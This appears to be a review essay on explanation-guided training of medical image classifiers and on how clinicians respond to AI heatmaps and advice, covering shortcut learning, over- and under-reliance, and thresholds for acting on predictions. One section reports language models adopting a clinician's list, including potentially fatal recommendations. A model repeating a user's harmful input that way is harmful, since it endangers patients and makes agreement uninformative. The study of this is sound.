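Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained four kinds of network to detect 14 abnormalities in 15,000 chest X-rays that radiologists had marked with boxes. During training, they penalized each network according to the share of the hottest part of each heatmap that fell outside the box for that abnormality. At full strength, the penalty raised the share of all heat inside the boxes from 5–14% to 40–63%. A tenth of that strength produced most of the gain.

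Accuracy changed much less. A score that combines false alarms and missed findings rose slightly for three networks and fell for the fourth, from 0.632 to 0.618. The fourth network's reported findings were correct less often (56%, down from 68%), but it detected more of the real findings (69%, up from 59%). The penalty seems mainly to have made this network more likely to report abnormalities, rather than worse at recognising them. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so the small differences could be due to chance.

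Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, compared strict and lenient guidance. Their own method, Locus, adds a penalty only when the average heat in the background, $\mathcal{A}_{bg}$, exceeds the average heat in the relevant anatomy, $\mathcal{A}_{fg}$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \max(0,\ \mathcal{A}_{bg} - \mathcal{A}_{fg})$$

The model can therefore use the surroundings as long as they don't dominate. The table compares Locus with two alternatives, one that applies a stricter penalty for any mismatch between the heatmap and the anatomy, and one that blacks out the background. The figures are percentages of correct answers for one type of network.

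| Task | No guidance | Background blacked out | Strict penalty | Locus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 84.0 | 76.9 | 81.2 | 86.5 |
| Cell types in tissue | 76.5 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| Bone tumours | 81.5 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| Scars in the heart muscle | 76.4 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 83.2 |

Strict guidance helped with bone tumours and heart scars but reduced accuracy on skin lesions, perhaps because the skin around a lesion contains useful information. Blacking out the background may also sometimes have removed part of the lesion, because software rather than dermatologists had outlined the anatomy, and Hossain and colleagues show that it can fail on images with hair or ruler marks.

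The results for Locus may make it look somewhat better than it is, because the team left out images whose label did not depend mainly on anatomy, such as X-rays with no abnormal finding. They also acknowledge that the method needs a clear target. In tumour microscopy, for example, it is uncertain whether the surrounding tissue should count as relevant. On breast ultrasound images, accuracy ranged from 85.7% to 87.8% as they varied the strength of the penalty, compared with 86.7% without it. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 98 images, in which case the penalty changed the number of correctly classified images by at most one.

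Guidance has a clearer purpose when there are very few training examples. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) trained models to distinguish three classes using one, three or five examples of each. Models guided by expert-marked regions were more accurate in all three settings, and a moderate penalty worked best. This makes sense because many possible patterns fit five labelled scans, and an outline rules out most of them.

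### Accuracy when the hospital changes

Faruqui and Dubey, like Hossain's team, tested their models on images from the same collections they had used for training. Hossain's team also blurred the test images and changed their brightness. Locus held up better than ordinary training under these changes, but that doesn't show how it would perform on images from another hospital. Good results on familiar data can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports that a conventional network for tuberculosis screening was nearly perfect on new X-rays from the source of its training data and much worse on two outside collections. That network had no expert guidance, so the result doesn't show whether guidance would have narrowed the gap.

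Viviano, Simpson and colleagues came closer to answering this in an older paper, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019). They trained models to detect an enlarged heart using X-rays from two sources. In one version, 90% of the training patients with the disease came from one source, and in the test data 90% came from the other, so a model that had learned to recognise the source would do badly. In a second version, the disease was equally common at both sources. They ran a similar pair of experiments on pneumonia, replacing the source with the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient.

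The table gives the average AUC over ten training runs. GradMask and Ross's penalty both discourage sensitivity to pixels outside the marked region. ActDiff trains the model to process an image the same way whether or not the pixels outside the region are scrambled. The scrambled-background models were trained only on images with those pixels scrambled.

| Training method | Heart, link reversed | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, link reversed | Pneumonia, no link |
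|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Ross's penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Guidance was useful mainly when the training data contained a shortcut that reversed in the test data. The benefit was clearest for pneumonia, where ordinary training did far worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.20, and ActDiff raised it to 0.68. Without a shortcut, ActDiff lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.60, and scrambling the background brought the model down to chance. GradMask barely reduced performance when there was no shortcut, but with the reversed link in the pneumonia data it only brought the model up to chance. Ross's penalty did not help on either task, although it had worked on the handwritten digits.

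These figures may overstate how well guidance would work in practice, because Viviano and colleagues chose the settings for each method using validation data in which the link was already reversed. A developer with data from a single hospital couldn't do that. No method brought a model trained on linked data close to the AUC of 0.93 that ordinary training reached when the disease was equally common at both sources. Collecting balanced data, where a developer can, looks like a better remedy than a penalty.

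Better predictions did not reliably come with better heatmaps. When ActDiff improved the pneumonia model, the model's heatmaps overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes on all three measures. Viviano and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a pattern inside the marked region and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A penalty on the background also cannot remove a shortcut inside the region, such as a chest tube.

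### Checking that reliance has changed

When a model has been trained to keep its heatmaps inside the expert's box, finding them there is weak evidence that it has learned medicine. Faruqui and Dubey used Grad-CAM heatmaps in both the training penalty and the evaluation, and they caution that the improvement doesn't establish faithfulness.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested this on brain tumour MRI. They trained a network so that when an image is flipped or cropped, its heatmap changes to match. Training did not use the tumour outlines, but the share of heat inside the tumour still rose from 11% to 18%. On three ablation-based tests of faithfulness, the heatmaps did better on one, worse on another and the same on the third.

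These results don't prove that the network's reliance stayed the same. If a heatmap moves towards the tumour and is as faithful as before, the network may also have come to rely more on the tumour. The faithfulness tests measure how well each heatmap describes its own model, not whether one model uses the tumour more than the other. A more direct test would blank out the tumour for both models and compare how much accuracy each loses. This would be especially useful on this dataset, because earlier research showed that a model can identify the tumour type from parts of the image outside the tumour.

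*Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) presents a method for training a cancer classifier to rely on the shapes of cell nuclei, in the hope that it will work better on microscope images from elsewhere. When the researchers blacked out the nuclei and a margin around them, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Blacking out parts of an image can exaggerate how much a classifier relies on them, but the result is consistent with the training having worked. Such training can also sacrifice useful information, since a classifier that depends this heavily on nuclei would make little use of the supporting tissue that predicted survival in Beck's breast cancer study.

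### Language models that adopt the clinician's answer

A language model can come to agree with a clinician without retraining if the clinician's opinion is part of its input. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 61 published case records and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis.

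When the clinician's list came from an expert, the share of runs in which the model and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 66% to 94%, and the share for next steps rose from 20% to 54%. All 21 versions also became more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20 percentage points on average. But the expert's list always contained that diagnosis, so a model could have improved just by copying it. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from copying or from better reasoning.

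They also gave the models a list from an imagined inexperienced clinician, which left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that could harm the patient. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions, and was 30 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models repeated 32% of the recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for current ones. Because the results varied between models, a hospital would need to test the one it uses.

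Besides the loss of 5 points, copying makes agreement between the model and the clinician less informative. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the clinician is right 80% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree in 71% of cases and are both right in 68%, so when they agree, they are right 96% of the time. If the model instead copies the clinician half the time and otherwise decides independently, they agree more often but are right in only 87% of the cases where they agree. If the model always copies, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, the same as the clinician alone.

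Some precautions reduced the copying. When Lopez and colleagues told three models that the clinician was uncertain, the models recovered their lost accuracy and still benefited from expert input. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the repetition of potentially fatal recommendations from 32% to 5%. A clinician who wants an independent second opinion can also ask for the model's answer before giving their own.

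## How clinicians act when an explanation agrees or disagrees with them

A clinician who sees a surprising explanation may reject a wrong AI answer, reject a correct one, or look at the case again before deciding. Over-reliance means following a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance means overriding a correct one. To tell whether an explanation causes either, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without it.

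### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations did not improve on AI predictions alone. The study recruited 35 neurosurgeons across Canada, 21 of them residents. They graded the glioma in each of 25 MRI scans three times, first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing a heatmap for that answer. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

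The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

In the study's 759 decisions, the doctors initially disagreed with the AI 144 times, and the AI was right in 94 of those cases. After seeing its answer, they switched to it in 36 of the 94 cases where it was right (38%) and 8 of the 50 where it was wrong (16%). They were therefore already more likely to follow the AI when it was right, before they saw any heatmap.

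The heatmap then changed very little. Doctors revised only 13 of the 759 decisions after seeing it.

| Change after the heatmap | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor moved to the AI's answer | 6 | 2 |
| Doctor moved away from the AI's answer | 2 | 3 |

Doctors rejected a wrong answer three times and a correct one twice. Nine of the 13 changes were improvements, but that is too few to show heatmaps help. The evidence about wrong answers is especially limited because it comes from only three scans, which the doctors graded a total of 89 times.

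Some doctors did look again but learned little. One tried to tell whether a highlighted region was dead tissue at the centre of the tumour, then noticed that the heatmap had left out a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere, and ended up confused. Another wanted to know why the heatmap had highlighted areas outside the tumour. A third said that disagreement with the AI's answer had already caused doctors "to pause and then go through the images", a response that doesn't require a heatmap.

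The regions that confused doctors may have been faults in the heatmaps rather than areas the model relied on. Jin and colleagues used SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful of 16 methods in their tests, but it had done very badly on the synthetic scans in their earlier evaluation.

### Plausible heatmaps and agreement with the AI

The doctors rated how well each heatmap matched their clinical judgement, and they gave higher ratings when their final grade agreed with the AI's. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* adjusts this comparison for how easy each scan was to grade and concludes that plausible heatmaps make doctors more likely to agree with the AI.

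The order of events makes that conclusion doubtful. The lower ratings come from 95 decisions in which the doctor's final grade differed from the AI's. Doctors switched away from the AI's answer only five times after seeing a heatmap, so in at least 90 of the 95 they had already disagreed before it appeared, and an implausible heatmap can't have been the cause. A plausible heatmap might have ended some disagreements, but doctors switched to the AI's answer only eight times after seeing a heatmap.

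The doctors' decisions may instead have influenced their ratings of the heatmaps. A doctor who has decided that a tumour is low-grade may find a heatmap unconvincing because it supports a high grade. Adjusting for the difficulty of the scan doesn't rule this out, since two doctors can disagree about the same scan and then judge the same heatmap differently. Ratings of a single heatmap did vary widely, with standard deviations between 2.4 and 3.0 on a scale of 0 to 10.

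Plausibility was also an unreliable guide to whether the AI was right. One heatmap for a correct answer had an average plausibility rating of only 3.13, while one for an apparently wrong answer averaged 6.65. The second may not be a misleading explanation, because Jin and colleagues flag a problem with the recorded grade for that scan. If the record is wrong, the AI may have been right and the doctors may have had good reason to find its heatmap plausible.

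### Confirmation bias

A clinician who already agrees with the AI has little reason to examine its explanation. Before showing each heatmap, Jin and colleagues asked the doctors whether they wanted to see it. The doctors were significantly more likely to say yes when the AI disagreed with their first judgement. About two thirds wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of their scans. Five never wanted one, and three always did.

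Doctors are partly justified in checking less when the AI agrees with them. When the doctor and the AI agreed at first, both were right in 576 of 615 cases (94%). When they disagreed, the doctor was right in 35% of cases, so a busy doctor should spend more time on the disagreements.

But doctors get no warning when the AI makes the same mistake they do. This initially happened 39 times, and doctors corrected none of these mistakes after seeing the AI's answer and at most three after seeing the heatmap. A surprising explanation could help most in these cases, because the doctor has no other reason to reconsider.

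Confirmation bias leads clinicians to treat an explanation that fits their first impression as new evidence that the impression was right. Whether it is evidence depends on how often explanations look plausible when the model's answer is wrong.

In the glioma study, initial agreement meant odds of about 15 to 1 that the answer was right. Suppose heatmaps look plausible for 80% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. A plausible heatmap then leaves the odds at 15 to 1, so a doctor who feels surer after seeing it is mistaken. If heatmaps instead look plausible for 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a plausible heatmap doubles the odds to 30 to 1. An implausible one lowers them to 5 to 1, which is a good reason to recheck the diagnosis but not to reverse it.

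The glioma study doesn't measure this bias directly. It recorded whether doctors wanted an explanation, not how carefully they examined it, and everyone saw the heatmaps regardless. A more direct test would show the same answer and heatmap to doctors with different first impressions and record how long each doctor spent checking them.

### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

An explanation can be useful because it looks wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would benefit from such explanations. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, read short descriptions of patients and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing each patient's breathing failure.

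Some of the AI answers came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted parts of the chest X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, but this difference was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

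To benefit from one of these heatmaps, a clinician had to notice what it highlighted, recognise it as a reason to doubt the answer, and then reach the right diagnosis alone. The accuracy figures can't show at which step clinicians failed, because a clinician who rejected the AI's answer and then chose another wrong diagnosis would count the same as one who never noticed the problem.

### Different reactions to the same explanations

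Averages can also hide opposite effects. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK to estimate how far along pregnancies were from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Each clinician assessed 65 images alone, then with the model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least a day apart.

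The explanations matched parts of the image with parts of training images. In effect, the explanation was that this fetus is about 30 weeks old because it looks like another 30-week fetus. Clinicians normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so both the task and the form of explanation were unfamiliar.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 days when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians could have been more accurate by following it more closely.

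Individual results varied much more. Six clinicians did better with explanations than with estimates alone and four did worse, with changes ranging from 7.1 days less error to 4.6 days more. One of the clinicians who improved most said that seeing which parts of the image the model used improved their trust and understanding. That clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images.

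Another clinician's agreement with the model fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician stopped revealing the model's predictions, writing that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". An unconvincing explanation can lead someone to ignore useful advice. But a third clinician, who sometimes found the explanations "completely off" and agreed with the model on only 37% of images, still reduced their error by 7.1 days.

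Nicolson and colleagues suspect that trust fell for some participants because the explanations did not match how they estimated age themselves. Matching every clinician would have been difficult, because each used almost eight different image features on average over the study, and about three for any one image.

To measure reliance, the team used a figure called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{revised estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

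A clinician who first estimates 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24 and settles on 23 has given the model's estimate a weight of 0.75. Ignoring the model gives a weight of 0, and adopting its estimate gives 1. The average weight was 0.65 when clinicians saw the estimate alone and 0.71 when they also saw explanations, which was not a significant change.

The team also counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician moved towards a model estimate that was better than their own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was worse. By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them, again not a significant difference. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

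Under that definition, a change that improves the clinician's estimate can count as over-reliance. Suppose a pregnancy is 200 days along, the clinician says 190 and the model says 215. If the clinician moves to 200, the new estimate is exactly right, but the change counts as over-reliance because the model was off by 15 days and the clinician by only 10. Studies of numerical estimates therefore also need to report the error in the clinician's final estimate.

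### Confidence and accuracy

The ultrasound clinicians' average confidence rose slightly, from 3.18 out of 5 in the first stage to 3.33 in the second and 3.39 in the third. Both increases were statistically significant, although explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. Some of the gain in confidence may have come from practice, because everyone completed the stages in the same order.

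Participants who found the explanations helpful gave both more 2s and more 4s as confidence ratings, and fewer 3s. Nicolson and colleagues interpret this as participants using the explanations to judge which estimates to trust. This would be an improvement only if the estimates they rated higher were also more accurate.

Patients benefit when doctors are less confident in the diagnoses they are more likely to get wrong, even if the doctors' accuracy stays the same. For example, two doctors might each diagnose 80 of 100 skin lesions correctly. One feels equally sure about all of them. The other is unsure about 25, including 15 of the 20 errors, and keeps patients safer than the first doctor does by referring those cases to a specialist.

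A 2026 experiment in *Nature Medicine* found this kind of benefit for primary-care physicians but not for people without clinical training. Both groups diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). They received an AI answer alone, with similar example images, or with a written explanation from a language model.

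When the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%, more than the other forms of help. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with written explanations and 14.6% with the answer alone. The explanations also often made them more confident in wrong answers. They worked mainly by persuading people, since lay people couldn't tell whether the features described were really there.

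If these figures are percentage points, lay people gain overall from explained answers when the AI is right more than about 61% of the time. A system that accurate could therefore raise their average accuracy while making its own errors more harmful.

Physicians resisted explanations that did not fit their clinical judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with written explanations and 25.8% with the AI answer alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with the explanations, their confidence better matched whether they were right. Digital Health Insights attributes this to physicians' background knowledge, which lets them evaluate what they read. The same resistance could lead a physician to dismiss a correct answer because its explanation was unfamiliar, and an average over all answers would not show how often that happens.

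### Novices and experts

Clinical experience may not reliably protect against misleading explanations, despite the contrast between lay people and physicians. Nicolson and colleagues cite an earlier study of antidepressant selection in which explanations for wrong predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. In their own study, neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit from explanations, but with ten participants they could have detected only a strong relationship.

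Novices may gain more from AI because they make more errors it can correct. In the glioma study, residents and fellows improved more than senior neurosurgeons. Nicolson and colleagues describe an X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped non-experts, while experts did not improve significantly. But a novice who gains from accepting correct answers may also be less able to recognise a wrong one, so a study has to report results separately for correct and incorrect AI answers.

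A hospital can't safely assume that the explanations clinicians like most are the ones that most improve care. In the ultrasound study, clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to improve more. But in a prescribing study by Nagendran and colleagues, which Nicolson's team cites, how useful clinicians said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations influenced their decisions.

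### Correct advice that clinicians ignore

When the AI is usually right, under-reliance may cause more errors than over-reliance, though concern about misleading explanations focuses on over-reliance. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* with 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians. Each looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans under three conditions: no AI, AI answers alone, and AI answers with the suspicious areas marked on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

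Under-reliance (rejecting correct AI answers) reduced diagnostic performance more than over-reliance (accepting wrong ones) did. Part of the reason may be that a system that is right 80% of the time gives four correct answers for every wrong one, so clinicians have more chances to under-rely. If a clinician reads 50 scans with such a system, rejecting 10% of the 40 correct answers causes four errors, and accepting 30% of the 10 wrong answers causes three. Under-reliance causes more errors here even though the clinician is three times as likely to accept a wrong answer as to reject a correct one.

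The glioma study has a similar pattern. The doctors' final answers differed from the AI's in 54 of the 670 decisions where the AI was right (8%) and matched it in 46 of the 89 where it was wrong (52%). In at least 36 of those 46 errors, the doctor had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer, so not all of them were due to over-reliance. Researchers can't tell from final decisions alone whether the AI misled a doctor or the doctor was already wrong.

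In the CT trial, correct AI answers with marked scans multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. For example, that would raise a clinician's accuracy from 80% to about 88%. Clinicians' confidence also rose, but the time saved, about two seconds per scan, was not statistically significant.

Yesil presents the markings as a way to reduce under-reliance, but the comparison doesn't establish that because it combines the effect of a correct answer with the effect of the markings. Isolating the markings would require comparing marked answers with unmarked ones, separately for correct and wrong answers. Yesil compares the two displays only on perceived usefulness, which clinicians, especially novices, rated slightly higher for the marked answers.

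### Separating faithfulness from plausibility

The glioma and ultrasound studies each used one explanation method, so they can't show whether a more faithful method would have changed the doctors' decisions. A better experiment would use two chest X-ray models that the researchers had deliberately built to rely on different inputs, one on a text marker and the other on the lungs. Half of the clinicians would see heatmaps highlighting the marker and half would see heatmaps highlighting the lungs, regardless of which model produced the answer.

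A heatmap highlighting the lungs would look equally plausible with either model, but it would be faithful only to the lung model. Suppose that at a new hospital the marker model is right 60% of the time, the lung model 85% and clinicians alone 80%. Suppose also that clinicians accept every answer that comes with a lung heatmap and decide alone when the heatmap highlights a marker.

| Model | Faithful heatmap | Unfaithful heatmap |
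|---|---|---|
| Relies on the marker | 80% (clinician rejects the answer) | 60% (clinician accepts it) |
| Relies on the lungs | 85% (clinician accepts the answer) | 80% (clinician rejects it) |

In this example, clinicians score 20 percentage points lower with an unfaithful heatmap than with a faithful one when the model is faulty, and 5 points lower when it is sound. Real clinicians would not follow such a strict rule, and the experiment would measure how far they depart from it. In the vignette study, clinicians gained little from heatmaps that exposed a bias, so the benefit of faithful heatmaps for the faulty model might be much smaller than 20 points.

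Such an experiment would need many more wrong answers than the three in the glioma study. It should also vary the order of the display. For example, some clinicians could see the explanation before the AI's answer, so that they judge the evidence before knowing which diagnosis it supports. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their doctors may have been reluctant to change a grade they had already given twice (anchoring).

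Doctors may respond to explanations differently on a ward than they did in these studies. The doctors in the glioma study had only the MRI and could not examine the patient, and the ultrasound study recorded only first reactions to an unfamiliar tool. Jin and colleagues compare their study to a phase II drug trial, which tests a treatment on a small scale. The next phase would be a randomised trial in clinical practice, where doctors can examine the patient, ask a colleague or order another test when an explanation surprises them.

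## How much disagreement to tolerate in different clinical tasks

The right response to an odd explanation depends on what the clinician is about to do. If a nurse checks on a patient because of an alert with an odd explanation and finds nothing wrong, the visit has taken a few minutes, but a surgeon who relies on a similar prediction to remove a kidney may permanently deprive the patient of a healthy organ.

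A hospital deciding how much disagreement to tolerate should first consider how much harm a wrong action would do and whether anyone could reverse it. A doctor can stop a drug after two days if it isn't helping, which limits the harm from a wrong prescription.

The time available to check matters too. A pathologist can stain another slice of a tumour before next week's treatment meeting, but a team resuscitating a patient can't wait for a scan.

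The evidence behind expert practice also varies from task to task. When a radiologist points to a tumour, a biopsy can often show whether the radiologist was right. The standard grade for knee osteoarthritis predicts pain poorly, so a model that departs from it isn't necessarily wrong about pain.

Hospitals also learn some outcomes much sooner than others. Ward staff find out within hours whether a patient got worse, so they can count how often alerts with odd explanations were right. Clinicians who predict ten-year heart risk may repeat a mistake for a decade before finding out. Even a quick outcome can be hard to interpret. If staff treat a patient promptly after a correct alert, the patient may never get worse, and the alert will then look false.

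### A threshold for acting

Let $p$ be the probability that a prediction is right when its explanation diverges from what experts expect. Let $B$ be the benefit of acting on the prediction if it is right and $H$ the harm if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile on average when

$$pB - (1-p)H > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

Suppose a model recommends an irreversible treatment that would do nine times as much harm if the prediction is wrong as good if it is right. With $H = 9$ and $B = 1$, the threshold is 0.90. Treatment brings an average gain of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.50 at a probability of 0.95, and an average loss of 0.50 at a probability of 0.85.

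If the prediction is a research lead, a wrong one wastes one follow-up analysis. With $H = 0.1$ and $B = 1$, the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. A researcher who follows up ten leads and finds that one is real gains 1 and loses 0.9, so the benefit slightly exceeds the harm.

How much disagreement to tolerate depends on the action a model prompts, not on the model itself. A single deterioration model might prompt a bedside visit, which needs little certainty, or a powerful drug, which needs much more. One senior doctor in the Australian interviews that Rahman reports would trust the tool to list the patients to see first, but added, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

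Patients may also weigh the same outcomes differently. If a patient judges the harm of an unnecessary operation to be four times the benefit of a necessary one, rather than nine times, that patient's threshold is 0.80.

The hardest number to obtain is $p$. A hospital has to estimate it only from predictions with odd explanations, because these may be less reliable than the model's overall accuracy suggests, and there may be few of them. If 27 of 30 such predictions were right, the observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. This result is too uncertain to show that the model meets a threshold of 0.90, but it is more than enough to justify a follow-up analysis.

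Clinicians can often check before they act. Suppose a check always reveals the truth and has a burden $C$, which includes any harm from the delay. Checking is better than acting at once if $C < (1-p)H$, and better than doing nothing if $C < pB$. For the irreversible treatment with $p = 0.86$, these limits are 1.26 and 0.86, so a check is worthwhile if its burden is below 0.86. For a research lead with $p = 0.20$, a preliminary check is worthwhile only if its burden is below 0.08, so the researcher might as well run the follow-up analysis, which has a burden of 0.1. In an emergency, the delay alone may do more harm than the check could prevent.

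### High stakes and weak expert practice

An explanation's agreement with experts helps only if it makes the prediction more likely to be right. A threshold of 0.90 therefore doesn't imply that dangerous decisions require such agreement.

The table shows four invented models. In those where agreement is informative, explanations match expert expectations for 80% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones, while in those where it is uninformative, they match for 80% of correct and wrong predictions alike.

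| Model's accuracy | Agreement with experts | Probability of being right if the explanation agrees | Probability of being right if it diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Informative | 97% | 86% |
| 95% | Uninformative | 95% | 95% |
| 85% | Informative | 92% | 65% |
| 85% | Uninformative | 85% | 85% |

A hospital could give the irreversible treatment only when the explanation agrees with experts. Where agreement is informative, this policy works for both models, because the probability is above 0.90 when the explanation agrees and below 0.90 when it diverges.

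If agreement with clinicians' expectations doesn't predict whether the model is right, the policy fails with both models. With the more accurate model, it denies treatment to a fifth of patients, even though their predictions are as reliable as everyone else's. With the less accurate model, it allows treatment for 800 of every 1,000 patients, even though their predictions have only a 0.85 probability of being right. The hospital should not treat any of these 800 based on the prediction alone, but the matching explanations may make staff feel safer doing so.

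Agreement is probably uninformative where expert practice rests on weak evidence. Doctors once expected antiarrhythmic drugs to protect patients after a heart attack, and a model that advised against the drugs would have disagreed with them and been right. In such cases a hospital needs other evidence to judge the prediction, such as another test or a trial.

Experts may be good at recognising inputs that can't matter, even when they are poor at ranking those that do. A radiologist whose osteoarthritis grades predict pain badly still knows that a text marker in the corner of an X-ray doesn't cause knee pain, so a heatmap that highlights the marker gives the hospital reason to test the model. The radiologist's surprise is much weaker evidence of a fault when the heatmap highlights a part of the bone they wouldn't normally consider.

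### Applying the threshold to five tasks

The harms and benefits in the table are invented, and they are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Action | Harm if wrong | Benefit if right | Threshold | Response to a divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a lesion | Biopsy of the marked spot | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | Second reading |
| Intensive-care alert | Bedside visit | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | Visit anyway and review the model later |
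| Choosing a treatment | Irreversible treatment | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | Further testing, or rejection if no test settles the matter |
| Population screening | Recall for another test | 1 | 49 | 0.02 | Second reading, with a study if divergence is common |
| Biomarker research | Follow-up analysis | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | A study |

The case for requiring agreement is strongest when a model locates a lesion, because a radiologist can look at the place it marks on the scan. If the first radiologist sees nothing there, a second should look before anyone rejects the mark, since finding overlooked lesions is a main reason to use such a tool. If the second sees nothing either, the hospital can usually reject the mark, and it can test this policy by checking later scans. If more than 10% of the marks that both radiologists dismissed turn out to be cancer, they are rejecting too many.

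Wrong marks can do harm even without a biopsy. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which readers performed worse after seeing deliberately incorrect computer marks. If the model reports a lesion in the left lung but its heatmap highlights the edge of the image, the second reader can settle the diagnosis, but someone also has to find out why the model responded to the edge.

In intensive care, by contrast, a nurse should not ignore an alert just because it lists strange reasons, since a visit takes minutes and a missed deterioration can kill. Twelve of the 14 clinicians in Rahman's study said that an explanation would prompt them to review the patient or would be one consideration among many. The nurse's findings at the bedside can then justify treatment, whatever the model relied on.

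False alarms still do harm, because staff stop responding when they receive too many, as the clinicians in that study warned. The harm in the table has to include this. If a ward gets 100 alerts with odd explanations in a month and only two are right, the 2% rate is below the 5% threshold, and the hospital should change or switch off that kind of alert. It should base that decision on the monthly count rather than on a nurse's reaction to one explanation.

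Treatment choices need the most caution when the treatment is irreversible and the alternative is safe. If the model and experts rely on different inputs in such a case, doctors should seek more evidence, such as a biopsy or a specialist's opinion, and reject the recommendation if the probability that it is correct stays below 0.90. But not treating can also be irreversible. If an untreated tumour would spread, a correct decision to operate might bring a benefit of 9 rather than 1, which would lower the threshold to 0.50.

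Some disagreements with clinicians justify rejecting a treatment model before anyone considers a particular patient. One example is the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, because no extra test on one patient would correct the model.

Population screening involves small harms to very large numbers of people, most of them healthy. Suppose 100,000 people have a screening scan and 500 of them have cancer. The model flags 450 of those 500, along with 4,975 people who don't have cancer. Its explanations differ from what experts expect for 20% of the correct flags and 60% of the false ones.

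Among the 3,075 people with diverging explanations, 90 (2.9%) have cancer. This is above the 2% threshold, so the programme should not discard these flags outright. Discarding them would spare 2,985 people without cancer a recall but miss a fifth of the cancers the model found. A second reading is a sensible compromise, because a radiologist can reread the 3,075 scans without calling anyone back.

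A screening model that relies on a shortcut would repeat the same error across the whole population. If many explanations highlight the same unexpected feature, the programme needs to study the model as well as arrange second readings, and report the results separately for different groups of patients. It also has to follow up people the model cleared, because cancers the model missed may not appear for years.

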